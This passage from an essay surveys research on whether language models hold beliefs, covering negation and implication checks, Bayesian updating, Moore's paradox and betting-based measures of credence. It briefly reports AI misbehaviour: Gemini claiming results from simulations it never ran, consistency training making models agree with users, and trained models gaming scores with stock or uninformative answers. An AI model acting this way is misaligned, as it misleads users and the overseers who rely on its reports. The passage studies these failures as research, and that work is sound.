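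In 1982, the philosopher David Lewis wrote that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained this by saying that his beliefs were divided into fragments, which guided him in different situations and never all at once. It is natural to describe a language model the same way when it uses a fact correctly in planning a trip but gets it wrong in a quiz, though the description would also fit a system that has learned two unconnected patterns.

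People also break the rule about conjunctions. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) described Linda to 142 undergraduates as a bright, outspoken woman who had been concerned about social justice as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent chose the second, which can't be more probable than the first. Some critics think the students understood the question differently, for example by taking "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, but the students had beliefs about Linda either way.

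No believer could avoid such failures completely. A set of 100 separate sentences can be true or false in 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, which is more than 10³⁰. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) draws on an older result that checking a set of credences for full coherence belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a generally fast method. He concludes that people and machines can be coherent only up to a point.

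A language model can also fail for a reason that has no clear counterpart in these cases. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes two base models that called almost every negated statement false, including the true ones. Probes trained on their activations could still separate the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly. After further training, the models answered correctly, and the probes did as well as before. The original models therefore had information about which statements were true, but something went wrong between that information and the answer. A tester who saw only the answers would have missed this.

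### How much inconsistency belief allows

According to the principle of charity, only a largely coherent subject has any beliefs at all. The cases of Pierre and Nassau Street are compatible with this, because each involves one conflict in an otherwise coherent mind. Pierre knows where he lives, what a city is and how to ask for directions. If he contradicted himself about all of that too, we could no longer say what his two remarks about London were about.

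Hofweber and colleagues treat coherence as a standard that beliefs should meet, and they distinguish the irrational from the arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she falls short of a standard that applies to her, while a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it. An inconsistent language model could be either, so we can't tell from its inconsistency alone whether it has beliefs.

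Hofweber and colleagues think that whether a language model should be consistent depends on its training. A base model is trained to match text by millions of people who contradict one another, so it would do that task badly if it removed the contradictions. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, so they should aim for consistency. Hofweber and colleagues think the same standard applies to a model that developers have trained further to be truthful.

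Dragonevskiy goes further and defines understanding in terms of coherence. On his definition, a model understands a set of words to some degree if a bettor of limited skill can't make a guaranteed profit from the model's credences in related claims that use those words. This makes understanding measurable, but it also credits some understanding to systems that seem to have none. The forecaster that always answers 50 percent reaches the lowest level of his scale, which tests only negation and rephrasing. Dragonevskiy says coherence is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient.

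Coherence is much easier to defend as a requirement for belief than as a definition of it. Under both interpretationism and Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*, a model that contradicts itself on most subjects does not count as having beliefs. A representationalist could still attribute beliefs to it, since different parts of a network might hold conflicting representations. But none of these theories implies that a consistent system has beliefs.

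### How far a pass should move us

Since passing neither requires belief nor follows from it, we have to treat it as evidence and apply Bayes' rule. Take two hypotheses about a model's answers on France. On one, the model believes that Paris is the capital. On the other, it has only learned which wordings go with "yes" and which with "no". Suppose, for illustration, that a believer would pass a simple negation check with probability 0.95 and the pattern-learner with probability 0.90. These figures are made up, as are the others in this calculation. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.50 in each hypothesis should, after a pass, have a credence in belief of

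(0.50 × 0.95) / (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

The check has told her almost nothing. Now suppose the tester introduces a new fact and asks about a consequence that nobody has stated. She tells the model that the French government has moved the foreign ministry to Lille, and then asks where a diplomat with a meeting there next week should book a hotel. If a believer passes such a check with probability 0.80 and the pattern-learner with probability 0.10, a pass raises the credence to

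(0.50 × 0.80) / (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.10) ≈ 0.89.

The believer is less likely to pass this harder check than the simple one, but passing it is much better evidence of belief. The believer is 8 times as likely as the non-believer to pass the harder check, and only about 1.06 times as likely to pass the simple one.

It would take 39 independent passes on the simple check to provide as much evidence as one pass on the harder one, and passes on the simple check aren't independent. If a model has learned to answer "no" when a familiar sentence follows "Is it false that", it will do so for sentences about Paris, Rome and Madrid, so the second and third passes add very little to the first. A test with 10,000 similar questions can therefore measure very precisely how often a model passes and still be weak evidence that it believes anything.

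Failing the simple check is more informative than passing it. On the same figures, a believer fails with probability 0.05 and the pattern-learner with probability 0.10. A failure therefore lowers the credence that the model has beliefs from 0.50 to about 0.33, which counts against belief but is far from ruling it out. Failing the harder check lowers it further, to about 0.18.

### Designing a better check

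A good check is therefore one that a system without the belief would probably fail and a believer would probably pass. One way to design such a check is to use content that can't be in the training data. Paleka and colleagues asked about events that took place after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Invented facts, like the ministry's move to Lille, serve the same purpose, although they test what a model takes to be true within one conversation and not what it learned in training.

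A consistency check is also more informative when the second question shares little wording with the first. "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Is Paris not the capital of France?" differ by one word, and a model can handle that word without using the rest of the sentence. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside several models when a question such as "What is the capital of Spain?" becomes "What is not the capital of Spain?" Some parts of the network weaken the retrieval of "Madrid", while others promote a default alternative of the right kind, such as "Paris", which tends to be the same whatever the original answer was. "Paris" is a correct answer about Spain, but the model did not reach it by working out which city to exclude. The same method would give a wrong answer to "What is not the capital of France?"

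If the distance between the questions is too great, however, believers will start to fail as well. Most people couldn't say how a rise in Sri Lanka's rice harvest should change the chance that a rocket company reaches a certain value, and they might give incoherent answers if pressed. Paleka and colleagues filtered out odd combinations of this sort. Their results also suggest that some checks reveal more than others. They compared how badly a range of 2024 models violated each check with how inaccurate the models' forecasts were. For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on another. For a check on conditional probability,

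c(P) × c(Q given P) = c(P and Q),

it was 0.92 and 0.71. Accuracy isn't belief, the number of models was small, and better models tend to be better at everything. Still, negation was a poor guide even to accuracy.

Dragonevskiy explains why it helps to ask in several formats. Suppose the training text comes from two equally large groups of authors, one that affirms P and usually writes formally, and one that denies P and usually writes informally. If 70 percent of the formal text comes from the first group, a network that predicts the text perfectly will give P a probability of 0.7 when the question is formal and 0.3 when it is informal. Within each style its answers are coherent, because the probabilities of P and not-P add up to 1. Across the two styles, a bettor could buy a ticket on P for 30 cents and sell it for 70, and profit whether P is true or false. A larger network or more text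 of the same kind would not remove this inconsistency, because the network already predicts the text as well as possible. A check across formats can therefore distinguish a believer from a perfect mimic of both groups, which a check in a single format can't do.

The result of a consistency check also depends on how the tester reads the model's answers. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested one of Alibaba's Qwen models, whose credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1. The sum was off by 0.293 when the researchers used the probability of the first token, and by 0.122 when they used the probability the model wrote out. A single coherence score for the model would hide this difference.

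What a pass shows also depends on whether the tester asks the questions in one conversation or several. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) does both and treats the single conversation as the weaker test. A model that has just written "70 percent" can subtract that number from 100 and answer "30 percent" for the opposite outcome. Separate conversations remove this shortcut, but the tester should keep other conditions the same. *Revealed Rationality* recommends giving the model one role for a whole batch of questions, because it isn't clear that a model playing a weather forecaster should agree about the weather with one playing a character in a novel.

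### Training a model to pass

The calculation assumed that the pattern-learner hadn't been trained on the check. If developers do train a model on it, the pattern-learner's chance of passing might rise from 0.10 to 0.90 and the believer's from 0.80 to 0.95. A pass would then raise a credence of 0.50 to only about 0.51 again, even though the questions were no easier.

Researchers can train models for consistency in several ways. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method in which a model produces a claim, then writes further claims that follow from it or contradict it. The model estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A program then finds the most probable way of labelling the claims true or false without a contradiction, and the researchers train the model on the result.

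Suppose the model gives its first claim a probability of 0.6 and a contradictory claim 0.7. They can't both be true, which leaves three options:

| First claim | Contradictory claim | Score |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
| false | true | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 |
| false | false | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |

The program picks the second option, so the model learns to reject its own first claim. No person has to supply the right answer.

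Akyürek and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, and tested it on 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false. One pair said that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The model labelled both claims true in 34.4 percent of pairs before the training and 19.2 percent afterwards. The share of pairs in which it labelled both claims correctly rose from 36.8 to 49.6 percent. When the training used only contradictions, the model labelled both claims true in 12.0 percent of pairs.

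That last improvement is less impressive than it looks, because it came partly from the model affirming fewer claims, which is how the silent system passes. The paper's accuracy figures imply that the model in this version called both claims false in about 37 percent of pairs, up from about 18 percent before training. Two denials don't contradict each other, since Zendaya might have grown up in Canada, but one of them is wrong.

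Yoon and colleagues found a clearer example when they trained a Google model on questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" After ordinary training on suitable answers, the model stopped repeating the original answer in nearly all cases similar to the training data. But within a given category, such as cities, about 92 percent of its answers were now the same, up from 9 percent. Its success rate rose from 53.2 to 94.8 percent where this stock answer was acceptable, but fell from 34.2 to 18.8 percent where it was the answer to avoid. The model's average score had gone up because it had learned to give the stock answer. A different training method that Yoon and colleagues devised raised the success rate in both cases, though by less in the first.

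A model can easily become consistent without becoming more accurate. Dragonevskiy trained small models against an opponent that looked for profitable bets. Their losses on negation fell by about 99%, but in half the runs the models ended up giving uninformative credences. Training the credences to also match how often claims are true prevented this. A larger model was almost perfectly coherent while giving almost completely confident answers to most questions. Credences of 1 in a claim and 0 in its negation add up to 1, however poor the reasons for them. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models so that their descriptions of their own behaviour match what they do. If the description includes refusing certain requests but the model complies with them, the training can make the model refuse or change the description to a looser rule, and either counts as success.

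Gains on one check also may not carry over to others. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model for the probability of an event and of its negation, then adjusts the two answers so that they add up to 100 percent. If the model answers 60 percent to both, the forecaster changes each to 50 percent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the check used to adjust them, but were not reliably more accurate or better on other checks. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports early experiments with models that judge text against sets of rules, in which training on consistent examples generalised poorly to new cases.

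There is still a good case for training models to be consistent. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers usually judge each answer separately and so miss faults that appear only when they compare several answers, such as a model changing its answer to suit the user's opinion. The paper recommends training for consistency alongside the usual objectives, partly to prevent trivial solutions. It also mentions an experiment in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with users.

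Training a model to be consistent doesn't show that it lacks beliefs, either. Teachers train children to notice contradictions, and nobody thinks this makes the children's beliefs less real. DebateLab@KIT reports that its models became much more consistent after training on conclusions they had drawn from their own claims, and that a new claim affected related ones only after this training. On a dispositional theory of belief, a model that acquired these habits would be closer to having beliefs, however it acquired them. It is hard to tell whether a model has learned the general habits or only the trained answers, and finding out requires questions outside its training.

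Akyürek and colleagues trained a model on sentences such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" and then asked it who Karen Lawrence's child is. Such conclusions are obvious, but after ordinary training the model answered only 2.2 percent of these reversed questions correctly. Deductive closure training raised the score to 48.3 percent. The method helped less with descriptions such as "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany", where it raised the score on reversed questions from about 3 percent to between 11 and 16 percent.

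## How consistent language models' answers are

After ordinary training, Akyürek and colleagues' model could almost never answer a reversed question, such as who Karen Lawrence's child is. This kind of failure on the implication check is called the "reversal curse", a name researchers gave it in 2023. Tests since 2019 have also found models that treat a claim and its negation the same way.

### The record up to 2024

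Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested early models on sentences with a word missing. BERT, a Google model, completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". In the largest group of facts they tested, the larger version of BERT had the same first choice with and without a "not" in 45 percent of sentences, and one version of ELMo, an older model, did in 89 percent. Adding a stray word could also change the answer. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT filled the blank with "talk". Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models mostly picked words that often occur with the others in the sentence, regardless of the negation.

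The models had to fill every blank, so "Birds cannot fly" was not quite an assertion. BERT was also able to learn what "not" does, although predicting missing words had not taught it. Kassner and Schütze trained a fresh copy on an artificial language in which, for example, everything good is also "not bad". It memorised the sentences it saw but completed only about 20 percent of the new ones correctly. After further training on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly.

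*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) treated consistency as one sign of belief and tested models with about 100 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The models answered different wordings of the same question consistently less than 70 percent of the time. Results on implication were mixed, such as whether a model that accepts "A viper is a vertebrate" also accepts "A viper has a brain". When the researchers edited the weights to change one answer at a time, many of the connections between that answer and the others that changed made no sense. They concluded that the models had "belief-like qualities to only a limited extent". In the same year, another team built BeliefBank, a dataset for testing implication, and made a model more consistent by adding relevant information to its input, without changing the model itself.

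By 2024 researchers could ask chat models for probabilities. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used combinations of probabilities that must come to zero if the judgments are coherent. For rain and wind, one such combination is

P(rain) + P(wind) − P(rain and wind) − P(rain or wind) = 0.

Zhu and Griffiths asked language models for the probabilities of related events, then added and subtracted the answers in combinations that should equal zero under the rules of probability. The results often differed from zero, and in the same direction as people's. When they asked for the same probability many times, the models' answers varied most in the middle of the scale, as people's do.

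### Claims and their negations in 2026

Some newer models do very well on simple negation. *Beyond Calibration* cites a study in which the probabilities that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave to an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 1. The paper's own experiment shows that a smaller model can still do badly.

The researchers used 160 items. Most were pairs of sentences in which the first might imply the second, contradict it or do neither. The others were medical research questions whose answer was yes, no or inconclusive. For each of the three possible labels, they asked separately whether it was correct and whether it was not correct, which made 480 pairs of questions. They compared Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. They measured Qwen's answers both by the probability of its first token and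 by the probability it wrote out.

| Model and measure | "Yes" to both questions | "No" to both questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first token | 4 of 480 | 196 of 480 |
| Qwen, written probability | 47 of 480 | 10 of 480 |
| Jev | 31 of 480 | 1 of 480 |

Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation about 41 percent of the time when judged by its first token, but more often accepted both when judged by what it wrote. If Qwen had settled but contradictory beliefs about these items, we would expect the same kind of contradiction on both measures. The contradiction reverses instead, so much of the inconsistency must come from how the researchers elicited the answers. They had also switched off Qwen's reasoning, so these results only show how it answers without reasoning first.

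Jev's probabilities for pairs of opposites missed a sum of 1 by only 0.064 on average, but it was less consistent with three options. When asked about each of three labels in a separate question, it gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average. Testing Jev only on pairs of opposites would not have revealed most of this inconsistency.

### Misreading "not"

A model can give contradictory answers because it mishandles the word "not", as the two base models in *Represented but misread* did. Similarly, a voter who has a view about a ban can misread "Do you oppose the repeal of the ban?" and tick the wrong box. But if a model says in one conversation that the capital of France is Paris and in another that it is Lyon, the two answers really do conflict, since there is no "not" to mishandle.

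One way to tell these apart is to ask about the opposite of a claim without using "not". *Beyond Calibration* did this by asking whether the label was "either X or Y", which means it isn't the third. Qwen did worse on this version, though it should have done better if "not" were the problem. Exactly one of the three labels is right, so a coherent model's probabilities for "not X" must average two thirds across the three labels. Qwen's first-token probabilities fell short of that by 0.17 when the question used "not" and by 0.23 when it used "either … or". Qwen mainly had trouble with statements that exclude an option, however they were worded.

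Some of what looks like inconsistency about negation may be a general sensitivity to wording rather than a conflict between beliefs. Qwen's probabilities for two descriptions of the same event differed by 0.106 on average. *Beyond Calibration* also cites a test of Jev in which rewording a question changed the answer as much as negating it did.

Implication checks avoid the problem because they don't require negation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* used questions about future events, such as whether a coming Spider-Man film will score 95 percent or higher on a review site. A film that scores at least 95 has also scored at least 90, so the probability of scoring at least 90 can't be lower than the probability of scoring at least 95. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 and an older Qwen model ten forecasting scenarios for each of three rules. One rule covered implications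 like this one. The others required the probabilities of all possible outcomes to add up to 1, and an event to have the same probability under two descriptions.

When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions together, Gemini broke a rule in 10 percent of the scenarios and Gemma in 1 of 30. The paper concludes that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation that they use across conversations.

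This is the strongest evidence here against the idea that models have stable credences, though it applies only to questions of this type. Most people have no view about a film's future score either. Someone asked for the chance of a score of 90 one day and of 95 on another would make up a number each time, and the numbers might well conflict. It would be more worrying if a model were equally inconsistent about things it had learned thoroughly in training, like the capital of France.

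Accuracy complicates such comparisons, because a model that answers two related questions correctly will be consistent whether or not anything in it connects the two answers. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, by Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, therefore uses multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. The test measures only whether the model keeps choosing the same option as the text it is given gets longer.

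### Changing credences when evidence arrives

Coherence also applies to how credences change. Suppose a model gives a patient a 50 percent chance of flu and a 50 percent chance of a cold. It says that 90 percent of people with flu cough, and 10 percent of people with colds. If it then learns that the patient has a cough, its credence in flu should be

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

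A language model is inconsistent if the probability it gives after taking in evidence differs from the one that Bayes' rule implies, given the model's own earlier probabilities. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of gap in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, using only probabilities that the models supplied. They tried several ways of having a model take in evidence. Some produced updates very close to Bayes' rule, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb that the model had learned.

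The rules of thumb often did better on practical tasks than exact calculation from the model's stated probabilities. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that those probabilities are wrong. In the invented flu example, if 40 percent of people with colds actually cough, the correct credence is about 0.69, so the inconsistent answer of 0.7 is much closer to the truth than the consistent one. If the model's final answer is more accurate than the one its stated probabilities imply, those probabilities can't be a full record of what it has learned about coughs.

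*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* (2025) compared base models from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones followed Bayes' rule more closely when updating on new evidence. However, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models which updated roughly correctly at the start of a long interaction got worse at updating as it went on.

Models answer much more accurately when they reason first. In one experiment in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, models had to identify made-up proteins from made-up laboratory results, and the researchers gave them all the probabilities they needed. Without reasoning, the models' answers soon drifted far from the correct ones, but recent models that reasoned first were almost exactly right. When a harder version required a computer simulation, Gemini reported the output of simulations it had not run,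 but it solved the problem once it could run code.

This experiment shows that models can calculate with probabilities they are given, which a spreadsheet can also do. Another experiment, based on the game Twenty Questions, is more relevant because the probabilities came from the model. The researchers compared the probability it gave each possible animal after a series of answers with the probability implied by its judgments about each answer separately. With reasoning switched on, the larger Gemma model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

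### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that some sentences, such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," are absurd to assert even though they could be true. This one is true of anyone who hasn't noticed that it is raining. The usual explanation is that a person who sincerely asserts something presents herself as believing it. Someone who asserts Moore's sentence presents herself as believing that it is raining, then denies that she believes it. A negation check wouldn't catch this, because the two halves of the sentence don't contradict each other.

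Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models see what is wrong with such sentences. They used Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and K2-Horizon families, each with and without reasoning. From 200 simple propositions they made three kinds of sentence:

- coherent: "The side gate is closed, but that's okay";
- Moorean: "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that";
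- contradictory: "The side gate is closed, but it isn't".

The models were told that someone called Robin had sincerely said a coherent sentence, a Moorean sentence or a contradiction, and were asked whether it made sense. Overall, they accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often and the contradictions least often, which is also how people rank them. With reasoning, every model family accepted the Moorean sentences less often, but while Qwen and Haiku rejected them, Gemma and K2 still accepted them about half the time.

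To test whether the models had only memorised that sentences ending in "but I don't believe that" are odd, Zheng and colleagues reworded the second half of the sentences or put other material in the middle. No model family accepted the altered sentences more often than the originals, although a few individual models did.

They also kept the sentence the same and changed what Robin was doing. A teacher asks her to read aloud the sentence on her worksheet, "The side gate is closed", and then add a comment. Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This is sensible, because she isn't asserting that the gate is closed. The models' acceptance of the Moorean sentence rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. Their acceptance of the coherent sentence rose by 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. They also tried "It's my turn, but I don't believe that",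 where Robin isn't reading the first half aloud. Acceptance of this sentence fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. So the models were mostly responding to whether Robin was asserting the sentence, and not just to the classroom setting.

### A mismatch between speaker and listener

Someone could reach these verdicts by thinking about what Robin has seen, what she believes and what she would therefore say, or by remembering that philosophers consider such sentences absurd. Zheng and colleagues tried to find out which the models do.

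They described twelve situations Robin might be in. In one, she has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe, but it frightens her and she believes it isn't safe. For each situation, a model rated how likely she was to say that the walkway is safe, that it isn't, that she doesn't know, or the Moorean sentence "It's safe, but I don't believe that". These ratings showed how the model predicts what a speaker will say. In a separate task, the model read one of the four sentences and rated how likely it was that Robin was in each situation, which showed how it interprets a sentence as a listener.

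The two sets of ratings should fit together. By Bayes' rule,

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation).

If Robin would never say the sentence in some situation, then someone who hears it should rule that situation out, however common it is.

Most of the models broke this rule. In the walkway case, Haiku and nearly all the Qwen and Gemma models indicated that Robin would say the walkway isn't safe, in line with her belief and against her evidence, which ruled out the Moorean sentence. But when most of the same models started from the Moorean sentence, they treated the frightened Robin as someone who might well have said it. The families made this kind of error in 2 to 34 percent of the situations in which their speaker would not use the sentence when they answered without reasoning, and in 27 to 58 percent when they answered with it.

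The measure may overstate the problem. The researchers counted a sentence as one Robin would not say if its probability fell clearly below a cut-off, which lay between 4 and 15 percent depending on the model. Suppose the cut-off is 10 percent and the twelve situations are equally common. If Robin would say the Moorean sentence with probability 0.04 in one of them and 0.01 in each of the others, the probability that she was in that one, given that she said it, is

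0.04 / (0.04 + 11 × 0.01) ≈ 0.27.

A listener who answered 27 percent would be consistent, but the study would record a mismatch. This could explain some of the errors, but it doesn't explain why reasoning made models less consistent here after making them more consistent in the probability tests.

Qwen and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 percent of their written chains of reasoning in the wording and classroom tests. When the models had no information about Robin's situation, they cited the paradox, or the rule that sincere assertion implies belief, in about 70 percent of the chains and rejected the sentence on that basis. In situations where the sentence was acceptable, the models usually reached that verdict by reinterpreting it, for example as a report of what Robin's notes said. In none of the chains did they use Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she could assert.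 Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". They acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its verdict, and that larger commercial models might behave differently.

### Robin's beliefs and the model's own

The study's questions were about Robin, so the answers provide little evidence about what the models themselves believe. A model might believe that the gate is closed and still be bad at working out what Robin's remark reveals about her. A three-year-old has many beliefs but can't explain what is wrong with Moore's sentence. A perfect score would not have shown that the models have beliefs either, since philosophers have written about the paradox for decades and the models had evidently learned from some of that writing.

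The result matters more under Davidson's stricter requirement, which ties belief to interpreting what others say. The mismatch is some evidence that these models don't connect what Robin says with what she believes in a single, coherent way. But it's possible to understand a rule learned from books. A philosophy student asked about Robin's sentence would probably mention Moore too. The models also applied the rule correctly when Robin was only reading aloud.

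A test of the models' own beliefs would have to look at what they assert for themselves. Suppose a chat model tells a user that Paris is the capital of France but, when asked if it believes this, says that as an AI it doesn't believe anything. Together, these statements amount to "Paris is the capital of France, but I don't believe that it is." If a person said this, we would conclude that she wasn't sincere about one half or didn't understand what she was saying. A model could also say it because developers trained it to deny having beliefs, in which case the denial is poor evidence about whether it has any.

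## Whether stated probabilities predict decisions

If we ask a chat model whether it believes that Paris is the capital of France, we get only another statement. With people, we can also watch what they do. A man who says the ice on a lake is safe but walks around the lake probably doubts what he said, unless he has another reason to take the longer route. According to all the main theories of belief, beliefs guide choices, so a choice that fits what someone says is further evidence that they believe it.

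A language model's decisions, like its stated probabilities, are usually text, such as "decline the bet". They are still a harder test than asking about the same fact again, because the model has to consider both how likely something is and what is at stake.

### Bets and incentives

In 1926 the British philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring someone's credence in a claim, or how strongly she believes it, by how far she would act on it. In one example, a traveller thinks she is probably on the right road and sees someone across the fields who could tell her. Suppose the wrong road would delay her by an hour, and she would spend up to 15 minutes going over to ask. She would accept a delay of up to a quarter of the one she risks, so her credence that she is on the wrong road is 0.25. Bets measure credence in the same way. Leonard Savage later proved that anyone whose preferences are coherent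 enough acts as if she were maximising expected utility with some set of credences. The computer scientist Bryan Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, says that we can call those credences her beliefs.

Economists who want honest forecasts often use a proper scoring rule, a payment scheme under which a forecaster does best by reporting her real credence. One such rule charges her the square of her error. If her credence is p and she reports r, her expected penalty is

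p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when r = p. With a credence of 0.7, she expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 0.7 and 0.30 by claiming to be certain. If the penalty were the plain error instead of its square, she would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 by claiming certainty, so the rule would encourage her to exaggerate.

All this assumes that the forecaster wants the money. Nobody can pay a language model in the ordinary sense, and it may not care about points. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) had models bet a made-up currency called LLMCoin, but concedes that the experiment did very little to convince the models that the currency mattered. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) told models that their answers would receive a squared-error penalty. OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek's R1 gave much the same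 probabilities as before, while Meta's Llama-4 Scout gave noticeably different ones. The first two models could already have been reporting their credences, or the penalty could have given them no incentive.

Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the model a goal, such as winning points, and checking whether its choices fit that goal. They can also assume no particular goal and look for a pattern that any reasonable decision maker would show.

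### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder combined these approaches. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, each case was a profile from an American health survey, such as a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure, and the unknown was whether the person had chronic kidney disease. In the second domain, each case was the transcript of an unfinished game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a particular player was one. In the third, each case was a social science experiment, and the model had to predict which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

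The researchers asked for 16 outputs per case. Three were judgements of probability: a number, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice between five ranges. The other thirteen were yes-or-no decisions. One simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. The remaining twelve consisted of four decisions, each presented in three ways. One of the four was:

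- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 percent;
- decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one;
- accept or decline a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if he doesn't.

For someone who cares only about the average result, these are the same decision. With a credence of c, the bet has an expected value of

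2c − (1 − c) = 3c − 1,

which is positive when c is above 1/3. A model that gives the disease a probability of 0.6 should expect to gain 0.8 points, so if it declines, there is a mismatch to explain. The model may avoid bets in general, the 0.6 may not be what guides its decisions, or nothing stable may guide them. One pair of answers can't show which explanation is right.

Smolin and Wilder therefore fitted all 16 answers together. They supposed that the model has a single hidden degree of belief about each case, z, between 0 and 1. Its stated probability should be z on average, and its chance of saying "yes" to decision j should follow

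logit P(yes to j | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), with βⱼ > 0.

The logit of a probability is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is negative below one half and positive above it. αⱼ measures the model's tendency to answer "yes" to decision j, and βⱼ measures how sharply its answer depends on z. Both are constant within a domain, while z varies from case to case. If α were 1.39 and β were 2 for the bet above, the model would accept it 20 percent of the time when z is 0.2, half the time when z is 1/3, and 90 percent of the time when z is 0.6.

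Under the formula, a higher z must always make "yes" more likely, and nothing else about the case may affect the decision once z is fixed. If a model mostly screened elderly patients but mostly bet on overweight ones having the disease, no single number per patient would fit both sets of decisions. These restrictions are necessary because one number with enough decimal places can encode any set of answers.

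The researchers fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. For each new case, they estimated z from the three probability judgements to predict the decisions, then from the decisions to predict the judgements. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5, and predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. The predictions also accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in these models' answers (R²). Weaker models scored much lower on both measures. As z rose, their decisions shifted towards "yes" only weakly and noisily, whereas strong models came close to switching from "no" to "yes" at a fixed value of z.

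Adding a second hidden number for each case didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the most capable models, the formula still worked, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.8, when the researchers tested it on a way of presenting the decision, or a whole domain, that they had left out of the fitting. For weaker models, the predictions became significantly worse in these tests, which suggests that the formula was partly fitting their habits with particular kinds of question.

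People rarely have time to ask a model 16 questions about one patient, but for the best models, the single stated probability captured more than 90 percent of the predictive power of the other answers combined. However, the models were told to reason before answering every question. A strong model might have written down a probability each time and compared it with the threshold. If so, the estimate that guided its decision may have existed only in the text it had just produced.

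The study also helps to explain the model that states 0.6 and declines the bet. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it wasn't framed as a bet. Such a model might accept a bet only when z is above, say, 0.7, even though its other decisions depend on the same z. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be ordinary risk aversion. They think even weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though not necessarily ones they hold as probabilities. In GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined in this way, the framing made little difference.

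### Branching lines of reasoning

To find out how much a model's written reasoning affects its credence, Smolin and Wilder ran a further experiment on DeepSeek V3.2 and Google's Gemma 3 12B. They had each model reason five separate times about each case, without requesting a number. They then continued each line of reasoning five times by asking for a probability. With 30 cases, this produced 750 probabilities per model in each domain.

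Differences between lines of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case. For example, a model might give answers near 30 percent after reasoning mainly about the patient's age, but near 10 percent after reasoning mainly about his lack of diabetes.

The decisions also shifted from one line of reasoning to another. For each case, the researchers took 20 lines of reasoning and asked all 16 questions after each one. They could predict a model's answers better from its other answers after the same line than from its answers after a different line, though answers after a different line still helped. So a model seems to bring some opinion to a case from its training and then change it as it reasons.

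### Models that bet against themselves

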